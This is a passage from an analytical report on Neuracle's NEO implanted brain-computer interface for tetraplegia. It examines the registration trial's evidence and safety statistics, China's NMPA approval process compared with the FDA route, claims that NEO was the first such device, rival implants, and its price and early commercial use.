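The lack of blinding is a weakness, since a participant may try harder with the glove and an examiner who hopes it works may score generously. But ARAT records whether the block reached the shelf, which limits generous scoring. The device is approved to compensate for lost hand function rather than restore it, so a single-group trial was a reasonable way to test it.

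Recovery without the glove is harder to attribute to the implant, because the two scores were taken months apart. In between, the participants trained intensively and became familiar with the test, and they knew that they had received a new treatment. The entry rules could also have produced a small improvement by themselves. A rule that admits people with low scores will admit some who were having a bad day, and they would tend to score higher next time even if nothing had changed.

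The trial had some protection against these problems. Participants had been injured at least a year earlier and had been stable for at least six months, so a large spontaneous recovery in the following three months would be unusual. Fudan University describes them as patients whose rehabilitation had stalled. But patients who stall under ordinary therapy might still improve with several hours of daily practice, and probably few of the participants had practiced that much before.

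Three changes would have made the recovery result more convincing without a sham implant. The examiners could have repeated ARAT several times before surgery, to check that scores were stable and let participants get used to the tasks. Each participant could also have trained with the same glove for three months before the operation, closing it with a button or a voice command. Any further gain after surgery would then be easier to credit to the implant, although gains from practice might have continued. Finally, independent examiners could have scored videos of the bare-hand tests in random order, without knowing which were recorded before the operation.

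The strongest design would have randomly assigned people to have the operation either immediately or six months later, with both groups training equally until then. Everyone would still have received the implant. Neuracle would probably have needed more participants, since a trial with two groups of 16 can reliably detect only a difference about as large as the standard deviation of the patients' gains. Recruitment would also have been slower. Neuracle had little reason to accept either drawback, because it was seeking approval for a glove that works while worn.

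### Five months of follow-up

By the December meeting, the 32 participants had lived with the implant for a combined just over 4,951 days, an average of about 155 days, or five months, each. The trial had begun only 198 days earlier, so no participant could have had the implant for longer than that.

The safety data were incomplete when the organisers announced that the trial had met its main endpoints. In the registered plan, those endpoints are the response rate at three months and adverse events, which the investigators were to record straight after surgery and again at three and six months. Only people who had their operations in the first two weeks of the trial could have reached six months by 4 December.

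The remaining checks probably took place before the approval. If every participant had completed the three-month test by the meeting, the last operation must have been in early September 2025. The last six-month check would then have been due in early March 2026, days before the NMPA registered the device on 13 March.

Some coverage of the approval refers to 18 months of data, which cannot have come from this trial because it started less than ten months before the approval. The figure must describe at most three of the four earlier feasibility patients, since Dong, the first patient in Shanghai, had had his implant for only 16 months when the NMPA approved the device.

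The feasibility study was also smaller than planned. BiotechHunter's *Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of an Implantable Neural...* gives a start date of 17 October 2023 and a target of nine participants at four hospitals. Later accounts consistently put the number at four people, and the reported total of 36 implants suggests that the other five never had surgery. The team may have moved on to the larger trial once it had enough experience.

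### What zero adverse events means

Pandaily reports no device-related adverse events of any severity and no device defects. An adverse event is any medical problem during a trial, whatever its cause. People with tetraplegia commonly get urinary infections and pressure sores, so some of the 32 patients almost certainly had such problems during the five months. The investigators must have judged that the device caused none of them.

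Those judgements can be difficult. If a wound becomes infected, one doctor may blame the operation and another the implant. A headache or worsening muscle spasms may have no obvious cause. For implanted BCIs, Tu recommends having specialists outside the trial decide what caused such problems. The registered endpoint covers all adverse events, so Neuracle should have the complete list, including any complications of the surgery.

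Even if every judgement was right, 32 people are too few to rule out fairly common complications. If each patient has a probability p of a device-related problem in the first few months, the chance that none of the 32 has one is (1 − p)³². Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

so the trial is compatible with a true risk of up to about 9%, using the usual 95% standard. Adding the four feasibility patients only lowers the limit to 8%.

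The limit is looser for problems that develop over years. The participants used the implant for a combined 4,951 days, or 13.6 years. By a similar calculation, zero events is compatible with as many as 22 device-related problems a year for every 100 users. The true rate is probably far lower, since a problem that common would very likely have appeared in the longer-term patients too. But the trial provides almost no evidence about problems that take many years to appear.

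The trial also excluded people at high risk from surgery, such as those who had an active infection, a very low platelet count or a clotting disorder, or who were taking drugs that prevent clots. Surgeons would probably turn most of them away in ordinary practice too. Hospitals that apply these rules less strictly would probably have more complications than the trial reported.

### What Neuracle has published

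There appears to be no journal paper on the 32 patients and no public technical review from the NMPA with their results. *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China*, published in July 2026, describes the size of the trial and the approval that followed, but gives NEO results only from the first patient. The preprint about him is still the best scientific account of the device. The public evidence on the trial is mainly news articles, statements from the company and its partner hospitals, and brokers' notes that repeat the same few numbers.

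The trial registry has not supplied the missing information. Syfrah's copy of the entry, from about May 2026, still lists the trial as "not yet recruiting", two months after the device was approved. Neuracle had last updated the entry on 25 May 2025, five days after the trial began. It also stated there that it would not share data on individual participants.

Neuracle's share prospectus may contain fuller figures. The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted the company's listing application on 11 June 2026, according to a newsletter from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2026). Neuracle is not yet profitable and applied under a rule for companies whose main business needs state approval, so it had a strong financial interest in the trial's success. Such an interest is normal for a medical device company, but it makes independent scrutiny of the results more important.

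A useful paper would define what counted as a response, name the scale used for the 10.71 points and list every adverse event, whatever its cause. It would also give each patient's scores with and without the glove at the same visit, which for 32 patients would fit on one page.

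## How the Chinese regulator cleared the device

Neuracle needed the NMPA's approval to sell NEO, but it did not have to publish its trial. The NMPA approved the device 99 days after the results meeting of 4 December 2025, which is quick for a new kind of brain implant. Much of the groundwork had been done earlier, because NEO had been in a special procedure for innovative devices since August 2024.

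### What Class III requires

China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, according to *監管概覽* (2026), the regulatory chapter of a draft Hong Kong share prospectus. The maker of a low-risk Class I device only files its details with the city authorities. Provincial regulators review Class II devices. The NMPA itself reviews Class III devices, such as NEO, and issues their registration certificates.

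Class III is a large category, with 25,686 certificates at the end of August 2025, according to *Medical Devices Regulation update in China* (Gao, 2025), a presentation by the NMPA's device registration department. The class determines who reviews a device, but not how many patients a trial must include or how long it must follow them.

An application must include a risk analysis, test reports, clinical evidence, instructions and labels, and quality-control documents. Makers of familiar devices can often rely on data from similar products, but there was no similar implant on the Chinese market, so in practice Neuracle needed its own trial. A company making Class III devices also needs a production licence from its provincial or municipal regulator, according to a second draft Hong Kong prospectus.

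### What special review offers

The current rules for the innovative route date from 2018. To enter it, a product has to be the first of its kind in China, compare well with the best abroad and have clear clinical value. The company must also hold a patent on the core technology and have a nearly finished design. The regulator publishes the names of the devices it intends to admit so that others can object. A batch of seven in October 2024 had a two-week objection period, according to Cisema's *China Innovative Medical Devices Entering NMPA Special Review Procedures in October 2024* (2024). (Cisema is a consultancy that helps companies register products in China.)

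Companies on this route get a contact person at the NMPA's review centre, technical advice before and during the trial, and priority once they apply. They still have to test their device, run a trial and pass a review. NeuroXess, a Shanghai rival that entered the procedure in July 2026, said it would use its place to speed up its multicentre trials and registration, both of which it still had to complete. Li Xiaojian, a professor who also founded a BCI company, therefore went too far in saying that the route bypasses the routine evaluation of Class III devices, a claim Qi (2026) quotes without comment in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*.

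When the NMPA admitted NEO in August 2024, at most three people had received the implant, so the regulator was judging the design and its early promise. Neuracle then had nine months before the trial's first operation to discuss the trial with the reviewers. If the two sides used that time as the procedure intends, the NMPA knew in advance that the trial would have no control group and that its main result would come after three months. Rejecting the application on those grounds a year later would have been awkward.

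Few devices take this route, though the number is growing. According to Gao, the NMPA approved one innovative device in 2014 and 65 in 2024. Those 65 made up about 0.5% of the Class III and imported-device registrations it granted that year.

### From results to approval

Neuracle apparently applied for registration after the December meeting. The technical review of a Class III device is normally limited to 90 working days, not counting the time a company spends answering questions, and the NMPA then has another 20 to decide. Because of the Chinese New Year holiday, only about 66 working days passed between the meeting and the approval. This was well within the normal limits, as expected for a priority application. *Chinese Startup Neuracle's BCI System Is First in World to Be Cleared* (Jin, 2026) confirms that NEO came through the innovative-product pathway.

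The review also overlapped with the trial. The last six-month checks were due only days before the approval, so an application filed in December could not have included them. Neuracle may have sent the later results during the review, or the NMPA may have decided that the earlier results were enough.

### One system for one use

The NMPA registered all of NEO's hardware and software as one system. This makes sense because the parts depend on one another. The glove is no use if it leaks, however good the decoder is, and even a safe glove can drop a hot drink if the decoder makes a mistake. The registration also limits the system to one purpose, helping people with a particular range of neck injuries to grip.

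Neuracle will probably want to change the software more often than any other part of the device. Under the registration rules, a company needs the NMPA's permission for any substantial change that could affect safety or effectiveness. Adding a second type of grip would almost certainly count as such a change, but calibrating the decoder for a new patient should not, because it is part of normal use.

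Many improvements fall between these two. In Announcement No. 63, a set of ten measures for advanced devices published in July 2025, the NMPA promised simpler requirements for AI devices when an update improves performance but leaves the core algorithm unchanged. If the NMPA treats NEO's decoder as AI, a correction for day-to-day drift in the signal might qualify, but replacing the classifier with a large neural network would not. The announcement also extends special review to changes in registered innovative devices, so Neuracle should not have to go through the ordinary review queue for a major update.

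The glove is a registered component too, so Neuracle would probably need to register the lighter version Xu has asked for before selling it. A wheelchair or a computer cursor would be a bigger step, since neither helps the user to grip. Neuracle would have to show that the decoder controls the new device safely. For a wheelchair, that means showing what happens when the decoder misreads the user in traffic.

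Neuracle would also need new evidence to get the device approved for other patients. The registration does not cover people paralysed by a stroke, for example, even though some of them might have a usable signal. The company is already running separate programmes for other conditions. Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports that the approved product is called NEO-ONE SCI and that a related device for drug-resistant epilepsy, NEO-ONE ANS, has reached a multicentre confirmatory trial. Work on stroke, leg movement and speech is at an earlier stage. Neuracle can presumably reuse some of its data on the casing, wireless power and surgery in later applications.

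### Does the approval carry conditions?

The NMPA has announced no conditions on the approval. Its public notice describes the system, the eligible patients and the result of the trial. Neither of two English translations, one of them GMT8press' *The first invasive brain-machine interface medical device approved for market*, mentions a condition or a required follow-up study. The registration certificate would set out any conditions, so their absence from a short press notice doesn't rule them out completely.

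China has a formal conditional approval, which lets a company sell a device while it finishes collecting evidence. It is meant for urgent needs, such as rare diseases, life-threatening illnesses without an effective treatment, and public health emergencies. Long-standing paralysis of the hands does not fit these categories well. The scheme's details were also unsettled during NEO's trial. Announcement No. 63 describes the NMPA as still exploring specific requirements for advanced devices.

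Like any company that sells a Class III device, Neuracle must monitor and report adverse events, maintain its quality system and renew NEO's five-year registration by March 2031. Revised manufacturing rules came into force on 1 November 2026, with new chapters on quality assurance, validation and work done by contractors, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The rules apply to all device makers and do not require Neuracle to follow its trial patients for any set period.

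Announcement No. 63 contains several plans for monitoring devices after approval, but they would do little for NEO at present. The NMPA supports companies that carry out studies after launch and wants to guide them towards evaluating their own products. It also plans to test active monitoring, in which the regulator looks for problems in collected data without waiting for reports. The test will start with cardiovascular implants.

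This leaves a gap because most of the open questions about NEO are long-term. Adverse event reports are good for detecting wound infections or device failures, but are less likely to show that patients have gradually stopped using the glove, or that the decoder needs recalibrating more often in the fourth year than in the first. A registry that recorded every patient's use and test scores once a year would help detect both problems, and would cost little with so few patients.

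### Policies before the approval

By the time the NMPA approved NEO, the government had been openly promoting BCIs for months. In Announcement No. 63, the NMPA committed to working with other departments to support them. In August 2025, seven government departments published an industry-wide plan that called for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and globally competitive companies by 2030, according to TechNode's *China issues first industry standard for brain-computer interface medical devices* (2025). In a presentation the following month, Gao said implanted BCIs would get priority for registration guidance and promised to speed up their arrival on the market.

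The technical rules were less developed. The first industry standard for BCI devices, which took effect on 1 January 2026, only defines terms. Gao lists two others in preparation, one on testing implanted stimulators that respond to brain signals and one on the quality of EEG datasets for training AI. Neither appears to specify how well a device like NEO should detect an attempted grasp. Six months before the NMPA approved an invasive BCI, Gao described the agency's review criteria for such devices as future work. Announcement No. 63 similarly lists methods for evaluating the safety and effectiveness of BCIs as a research project.

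NEO had to meet general standards, including those for electrical safety, software and materials in contact with the body. But the reviewers probably had to decide many questions about brain-computer interfaces case by case, such as how many false grasps are acceptable.

On 24 December 2025, apparently while NEO was under review, the regulator published a list of eight types of advanced device eligible for priority review. The NMPA's *国家药监局关于发布优先审批高端医疗器械目录（2025版）的通告* (2025) includes implanted BCIs that compensate for lost movement, sensation or speech, or that treat neurological or psychiatric illness. The review centre still checks whether each application qualifies for priority, publishes its decision and waits for objections. Applications that do not get priority go through the ordinary process.

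This list probably made little difference to how quickly NEO was approved, even though it came out less than three months before the approval, because NEO already had priority through special review. The list matters more to companies whose implants are too similar to NEO to count as the first of their kind in China.

According to The Standard, the NMPA said on the day of the approval that it had prioritised products like NEO, and noted that the latest five-year plan called BCIs a "future industry". A regulator can speed up a politically favoured industry without relaxing its standards, but the statement is a fair reason to want to see the evidence.

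### Rules that came afterwards

The NMPA issued its first guidelines on classifying and naming BCI devices on 30 June 2026, more than three months after it approved NEO. Wang (2026) reported them that day in *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*. The guidelines therefore did not govern NEO's application, though the reviewers may have worked on similar principles. China Briefing, a site for foreign investors, dates the drafts to March, the month of the approval.

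To count as a BCI medical device under the guidelines, a product must:

- measure signals from the brain or spinal cord, from inside or outside the body
- decode them in real time
- allow two-way interaction or closed-loop feedback between the patient and an external device
- aim to improve, restore or replace a function of the central nervous system.

Every implanted BCI is Class III, and so are most that record from outside the body. But a non-invasive system for movement training after a stroke can be Class II if it doesn't use AI. If it does, it is Class III, because an algorithm that misreads the patient's intention could cause an injury.

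Cisema's *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices* says that devices which only record or only stimulate are outside the scope of this guidance. They can still be medical devices, as ordinary deep brain stimulators are, so China Briefing is wrong to say that they fall outside medical device regulation entirely. Products for games or for enhancing healthy people do fall outside medical regulation, but their makers must label them as non-medical and can't claim that they treat anything.

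The guidelines also state that reviewers should judge a BCI as a complete system, not as software. The NMPA had already registered NEO as a complete system. Under the naming rules, a product's name must combine terms for how it makes contact, what technology it uses and what function it serves, followed by a core term. One of the official examples is NEO's registered name, "Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Hand Motor Function Compensation System". The NMPA appears to have approved its first implanted BCI and then built part of the general framework around it.

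Six days after the approval, China's market regulator listed a Medical Device Administration Law among its main legislative projects for 2026, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Government regulations currently cover medical devices, and a full law could change the duties of companies like Neuracle.

### The American route

An American company needs one permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an implanted BCI in people and another to sell it. The first is an investigational device exemption. The second is usually premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Companies normally provide this through a "pivotal" trial, the equivalent of Neuracle's registration trial.

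Between the two, a company can ask for the FDA's breakthrough designation, which resembles China's special review. The designation gives the company more contact with reviewers and priority for its application, but it does not permit sales, although news reports sometimes present it as a kind of approval. According to China Daily, by 2025 three invasive BCIs from Shanghai had entered China's special review and a fourth had entered the FDA's breakthrough programme.

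The table shows where the main American projects stood in the first half of 2026. It relies mostly on *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* by Paradromics, which competes with several of the other companies.

| Developer | Position with the FDA |
|---|---|
| BrainGate, a university consortium | Research in people under an exemption since 2009 |
| Neuralink | About 20 people implanted; design of the pivotal trial not settled |
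| Synchron | Six-patient, 12-month feasibility study complete; another under way |
| Paradromics | Exemption for a feasibility study granted in November 2025 |
| Precision Neuroscience | Clearance to sell, but only for temporary use |

None of them had premarket approval for a BCI that stays in the body, and Paradromics did not expect Neuralink to get it before 2027. The United States therefore very probably still had no such device on sale in December 2026. According to Fierce Biotech's *China approves first brain-computer interface implant for paralyzed patients*, Precision's April 2025 clearance covers brain mapping during open surgery. Precision got it through a simpler process for devices that resemble one already on the market. That process would be hard to use for a permanent implant with no predecessor.

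A lack of rules does not explain the American delay. In 2019 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for implanted BCIs, and it issued a final version in 2021. A Chinese translation of the draft, *瘫痪或截肢患者用植入式脑机接口（BCI）器械* (2019), covers software, sterility, wireless links, MRI safety, and bench tests of electrodes and leads. The guidance isn't binding, but it gave American developers detailed advice several years before the NMPA had its own review criteria.

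### Needless delay or thinner evidence?

Supporters of the Chinese approach can argue that the NMPA saved time without giving up much information. It advised Neuracle early, reviewed the application quickly and judged the device on a narrow claim that a short single-group trial could test. The people waiting for the device had often been unable to use their hands for a decade, and each extra year of review would have delayed any benefit to them.

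NEO's design made a quick decision easier to defend. You (2026), in MIT Technology Review, points to the device's less invasive position as well as to China's fast lane. The Next Web says China reached the market first by building a more modest device than Neuralink's. The FDA refused Neuralink permission for a human trial in 2022 and granted it in 2023, according to Scientific American. Reuters reported at the time that the agency's concerns included the battery, the risk that the fine threads would move through the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the implant without damaging tissue. NEO has no battery and no threads in the brain. The FDA might have moved faster with NEO than with Neuralink, so the gap between the two countries partly reflects what their companies chose to build.

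The main argument against the approval is that five months of average follow-up is short for an implant that people may keep for decades. Synchron followed its six patients for a year in a feasibility study, which comes before the pivotal trial. Li, who sells BCIs in China, told Global Times that American projects move more slowly but put more emphasis on robust clinical data. His company has no obvious reason to flatter American competitors, which makes the remark somewhat more credible.

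Critics can also point out that the NMPA has disclosed little about its review. When the FDA grants premarket approval, it publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data. China's review centre publishes reports on some innovative devices, but apparently not on NEO. The reviewers may have had good reasons for accepting a short trial, and may have seen reassuring data from the feasibility patients. But outsiders cannot check this, and the regulator was also under instructions to help the industry.

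The first reading is more convincing on the benefit and the second on long-term safety. The NMPA could also have kept its fast review but required a longer trial, waiting until every participant had used the implant for a year. The last operation was in about early September 2025, so with the same three months for review, NEO would have been ready for approval in December 2026, nine months later than it was. Surgeons had implanted the device in only 12 commercial patients by early November, so the wait would have postponed the operation for perhaps 15 or 20 people over those nine months and somewhat delayed later patients.

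A year of data on 32 people would have been worth that short delay, but the NMPA could have avoided any delay by approving NEO on the same day and publicly requiring Neuracle to follow all 32 for five years and report the results.

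## Whether NEO is the first of its kind

NEO appears to be the first implanted BCI that a company has been allowed to sell for long-term use. That claim rests on four conditions: the device goes inside the body, it decodes what the user intends to do, it stays in place for years, and patients can get it outside a trial. Earlier devices met two or three of these, but apparently none met all four.

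| Device | Implanted | Decodes intention | Long-term use | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IpsiHand, a hand brace controlled from the scalp | No | Yes | Yes | US, 2021 |
| Deep brain stimulators and NeuroPace's epilepsy implant | Yes | No | Yes | US, 1997 and 2013 |
| Research BCIs in Utrecht, Grenoble and Miami | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Precision Neuroscience's cortical array | Yes | Not as cleared | No | US, 2025 |
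| NEO | Yes | Yes | Yes | China, 2026 |

Reports often leave out one of the conditions under which NEO is the first. The headline in Scientific American calls NEO China's first brain implant for commercial use, but Chinese hospitals had been fitting deep brain stimulators, which are also brain implants, for many years. The article also says the US has approved no BCI for commercial use. That is true only of implanted BCIs. In April 2021 the FDA authorised IpsiHand, made by the American company Neurolutions, for people recovering from a stroke. IpsiHand works much like NEO but requires no surgery. It detects the intention to move the hand from signals at the scalp, then opens or closes a powered brace.

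Fudan University words the claim more carefully, calling NEO the first Class III implantable BCI to receive market approval. TechRadar's *China beats Elon Musk’s Neuralink to the world’s first commercial brain-computer interface* uses the date of the first commercial operation, in July 2026, instead of the approval in March. No rival came to market between those dates, so the choice doesn't affect whether NEO was first.

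### Stimulators that also record

Deep brain stimulators send electrical pulses to structures far below the cortex, usually to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Early models could not record brain activity. In 2013 the medical device company Medtronic announced the first human implants of a model that could, the Activa PC+S, according to *Advances in neurochemical measurements*. In a 2018 study, researchers adjusted the stimulation automatically using a rhythm that the device recorded from the cortex. This used 38–45% less energy than constant stimulation.

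NeuroPace, a Californian company, sells an implant that monitors the brain for signs of an epileptic seizure and responds with pulses meant to stop it. It normally has eight contacts, the same number as NEO, on two leads. The FDA approved it in 2013. Paradromics dates the approval of both this kind of implant and deep brain stimulators to the late 1990s, but that is right only for deep brain stimulators.

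These devices record brain activity, interpret it and act on the result, as a BCI does. Paradromics classifies them separately, as neuromodulation, because the recordings are used to guide treatment rather than to carry out the user's commands. NeuroPace's implant works without the user trying to do anything, whereas NEO's glove should stay open until the wearer tries to grasp something. The NMPA's June 2026 definition of a BCI requires interaction with an external device, so it also excludes NeuroPace's implant, which acts on the brain itself. But some researchers count passive systems as BCIs, and by their definition NeuroPace's implant was a commercial BCI more than 12 years before NEO.

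The same hardware can serve both purposes. Simeral, Hosman and colleagues (2021), in *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface*, note that researchers have used deep brain stimulators as platforms for wireless BCIs. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes a stroke patient who had received an implant from the German company CorTec to support recovery of movement and, in 2026, also used it to control a computer. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first documented case of one implant doing both.

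### Earlier BCIs in people's homes

People were using implanted BCIs at home long before NEO. In October 2015, surgeons in Utrecht placed electrodes over the motor cortex of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. They connected the electrodes to an Activa PC+S in her chest. She could select letters on a screen by trying to move her hand, which produced a "click".

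*Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that she relied on the implant more as she lost the ability to work an eye-controlled computer. Her use eventually declined, probably because the disease had damaged the part of the brain that produced the signal. She used the system for about seven years, more than twice as long as anyone has had NEO, and had replacement surgery during that time.

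An implant in Miami was closer to NEO in purpose. *Implantable brain–computer interface for neuroprosthetic-enabled volitional hand grasp restoration* (Cajigas, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a 21-year-old man with a complete C5 injury, who would fall within NEO's approved range. His electrodes lay under the dura, with a transmitter below the collarbone. When he tried to move his hand, the system stimulated the hand's muscles to close it. At home, he later used a mechanical hand brace instead of muscle stimulation.

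The decoder averaged 89.0% accuracy over 29 weeks in the laboratory and 88.3% when the participant controlled the brace at home. He also became faster and more accurate at lifting small objects and moving them to a target. This was essentially NEO's task, in the same kind of patient, more than two years before NEO's first operation. However, the study had only one participant and did not examine how stable the results were over time.

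### The claim to the first wireless epidural BCI

The separate claim that NEO began the first human trial of a wireless epidural BCI is wrong. On 21 June 2017, more than six years before NEO's first operation, surgeons in Grenoble put two wireless WIMAGINE implants into the tetraplegic man whose decoder Moly and colleagues later described. The electrodes rested on the dura, as NEO's do.

Each WIMAGINE implant has 64 contacts, so the man had 128 in all. Because the radio link was too slow to carry every signal, the team used 32 contacts on each side. That total of 64 was still eight times NEO's. He trained in the laboratory three days a month and, in the other weeks, at home three days a week.

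NEO's battery-free power was not new either, despite what Liu and colleagues wrote. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*, a 2023 paper on a later use of WIMAGINE, describes how one antenna in the implant receives power through the skin from an outer coil and another sends out the recordings by radio. In that study, the implants controlled a stimulator on the spinal cord to help a man walk.

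NEO is much smaller than WIMAGINE, whose case is 50 mm across and 7 to 12 mm thick. NEO's case is thinner and about half as wide. WIMAGINE needs a headset to hold two antennas in position, while a magnet holds NEO's outer coil in place. These differences matter to someone who puts the system on every day, but they are refinements of an existing kind of implant.

A BCI can be called wireless without being fully implanted. Simeral and colleagues reported the first human use of a wireless BCI that transmitted the full range of signals from inside the cortex, which they tested in two men with paralysis. The transmitters replaced the cables but attached to metal plugs that passed through the scalp. Performance hardly changed, and one man's median success rate at selecting targets was 97.9% without cables and 96.1% with them. NEO and WIMAGINE need neither the cables nor the plugs.

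### Precision's 30-day limit

Precision Neuroscience, a New York company, has the best competing claim to being first on the market. The FDA cleared its array in April 2025, 11 months before China approved NEO. The array is a thin film that lies on the brain's surface and has 1,024 electrodes. According to Paradromics, 37 patients had tested it.

The clearance allows the film to stay in place for up to 30 days, and US rules generally define an implant as a device meant to remain in the body for 30 days or more. The permitted use also differs from NEO's, as it covers brain mapping but not a paralysed person controlling a device at home.

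Whether Precision was first therefore depends on how broadly "BCI" is defined. Paradromics says the US has one approved BCI product, presumably Precision's, but also that none of the leading American companies has approval for long-term implantation. Fudan University's wording excludes Precision because the US puts such electrodes in Class II.

### What remains new

NEO's novelty is mainly commercial and regulatory. Researchers had already shown that a paralysed person could live with an implanted BCI for years and use one to control a grasp, and that an implant could work without a battery or a cable. Neuracle combined these features in a product that a national regulator allowed it to sell. It also tested that product at more hospitals and in more people than the Utrecht, Grenoble or Miami teams had tested theirs.

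This could make a practical difference to patients. Tu lists the loss of functions that participants may depend on as one of the problems reported with implanted BCIs. In a research study, that can happen when support ends. A product on sale is more likely to get lasting support, as long as the company stays in business.

### NEO and its rivals in late 2026

The table compares NEO with four competing systems. NEO's total combines the 36 people implanted before approval with the 12 commercial patients counted by early November 2026. The totals are hard to compare directly because some companies count short research implants and others count only long-term users.

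| System | Electrode site | Channels | People implanted | Tasks shown | Regulatory status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | On the dura | 8 | 48 | Grasping with a glove | On sale in China |
| Neuralink | Inside the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | Cursor control and typing | FDA permission for a pivotal trial |
| Synchron | Inside a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 in the first version, fewer in the second | 10 with the first version | Using an iPad and controlling household devices | Trial enrolment paused |
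| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | 421 | One temporary implant in 2025; total for the long-term trial not given | Brief recording during surgery; the trial targets speech | FDA permission for a feasibility trial |
| NeuroXess | Under the dura | 256 in earlier research implants | 54 early cases by December 2025 | Controlling a cursor, wheelchair and robotic arm | In China's special review; trial recruiting |

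Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had allowed it to start a pivotal trial called LINK. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS may be eligible, but that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last. Neuralink called LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the US. Neuracle had probably finished the operations for its equivalent trial in China more than a year earlier.

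Synchron had been ahead of Neuralink in getting the FDA's permission to test a permanently implanted BCI. Its six-patient study was the first such study that the FDA allowed a company to run, MedTech Dive reported. Surgeons thread the electrodes through a vein in the neck, so they don't need to open the skull. But Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that on 12 November the company paused enrolment in a trial of the implant's second version because of the performance of the lead between the electrodes and the implanted electronics. Synchron said that it had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not requested the pause.

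The vein also restricts where the electrodes can go. Huxiu cites a 2025 analysis of ten patients in which signals were stronger when the electrodes covered more of the motor cortex. NEO's surgeons can use scans to choose where to sew the strips, but they have to open the skull.

NeuroXess is NEO's closest rival in purpose. In *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*, Xu describes a 28-year-old man who had been paralysed below the shoulders for eight years. He could move a cursor within five days of starting to use the implant, and later operated a wheelchair and a robotic arm. NeuroXess said its system was only the second in the world with an internal battery. That claim has the same weakness as NEO's wireless claim, because the Activa PC+S in Utrecht already had a battery in the patient's chest in 2015.

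### First to market or technically ahead?

Paradromics argues in an article that being first to win approval doesn't mean China leads in the technology. It says NEO supports grasping, but full control of a robotic limb needs more information than electrodes outside the cortex can supply. Paradromics has a commercial interest in this argument because it is developing a competing implant whose electrodes enter the cortex. In the same article, the company calls for the US to approve and pay for BCIs more quickly, which would help its business.

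It also contains a clear mistake about NEO. It first describes the implant correctly as having eight contacts, but later as a high-density array with up to 256 channels, which eight contacts can't supply. The larger number may come from another Chinese device, such as one of NeuroXess's research implants. The error makes NEO look more advanced than it is, so it doesn't suggest bias against a rival, and correcting it strengthens the company's main point.

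*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used an implant other than NEO, with electrodes inside his cortex, for more than 3,800 hours at home over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, controlled his computer and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system identified more than 99% of them correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000.

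NEO's published decoder only chooses between grasping and rest, and its built-in delays let the user start a new grasp about every four seconds at best. NeuroXess reports a rate of 5.2 bits per second for its patient, equivalent to picking one of about 37 equally likely options every second. The Grenoble results show that even electrodes on the dura can do more than NEO does.

The reply is that many patients don't need that much information, since picking up a cup takes one command to close the hand and another to open it. A person who can already speak and use a phone might reasonably decide that abilities they don't need aren't worth having electrodes inside the brain. Avinash Singh, a BCI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told MIT Technology Review that NEO's design carries a lower risk of bleeding, scarring and loss of signal. Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois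 contrasts an American emphasis on exceptional performance with a Chinese emphasis on accessible technology.

A simpler operation could also suit more hospitals, and the 12 listed for NEO's trial are encouraging, but the argument is still partly a prediction. NEO's approval covers a narrow group of people with neck injuries, and it offers nothing to someone with ALS who mainly wants to speak. Neuralink's first British patient, who has motor neurone disease, was moving a cursor the day after surgery, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. An implant that controlled only a glove would not have met his needs, however safe it was.

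Nick Ramsey, a neuroscientist at Radboud University who worked on the Utrecht implant, told MIT Technology Review that a race implies an endpoint, and that it is hard to say where that would be for BCIs. Two devices are easier to compare when they are meant for the same people. NeuroXess is now recruiting for a trial that closely resembles Neuracle's. TrialX's *A Clinical Study of a Fully Implanted, Wireless and Functional BCI* describes a single group of patients with injuries from C2 to C6, an air-driven glove, and tests up to six months after surgery. The trial also requires the same minimum ARAT scores as Neuracle's for moving the hand to the mouth and head. If both companies published their patients' scores and complications in full, doctors could start to judge whether placing the electrodes under the dura adds enough benefit to justify opening it.

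## Price, insurance and use since approval

NEO has a list price of 475,000 yuan a set, or about $68,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, and China's basic medical insurance does not cover it. Between mid-July and early November 2026, surgeons implanted it in 12 commercial patients, about one every ten days. The price is probably one reason for the slow start, but hospitals also have much to arrange before they can offer the operation.

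### From the first prescription to the twelfth patient

The first commercial patient, Xu, had his operation at Huashan Hospital on 13 July 2026, ten years after his accident. In the four months between the approval and the operation, Neuracle produced its first batch, and Huashan brought the device into the hospital, filed its price with the insurance authorities and screened patients, according to Yicai's *脑机接口首张处方在上海开出，全球首例植入手术成功完成* (2026). Shanghai officials announced the operation two days later, when Xu was stable. He can now pick things up with the glove.

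By about the end of September, Neuracle had sold 13 sets, and surgeons had implanted eight of them. It also had more than 70 orders, some of them only expressions of interest. Beijing Business Daily's *无惧持续亏损 博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股* (2026) takes these figures from the company's written answers to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. If none of the 70 overlap with the sets already sold, filling these orders at the pace so far would take nearly two years.

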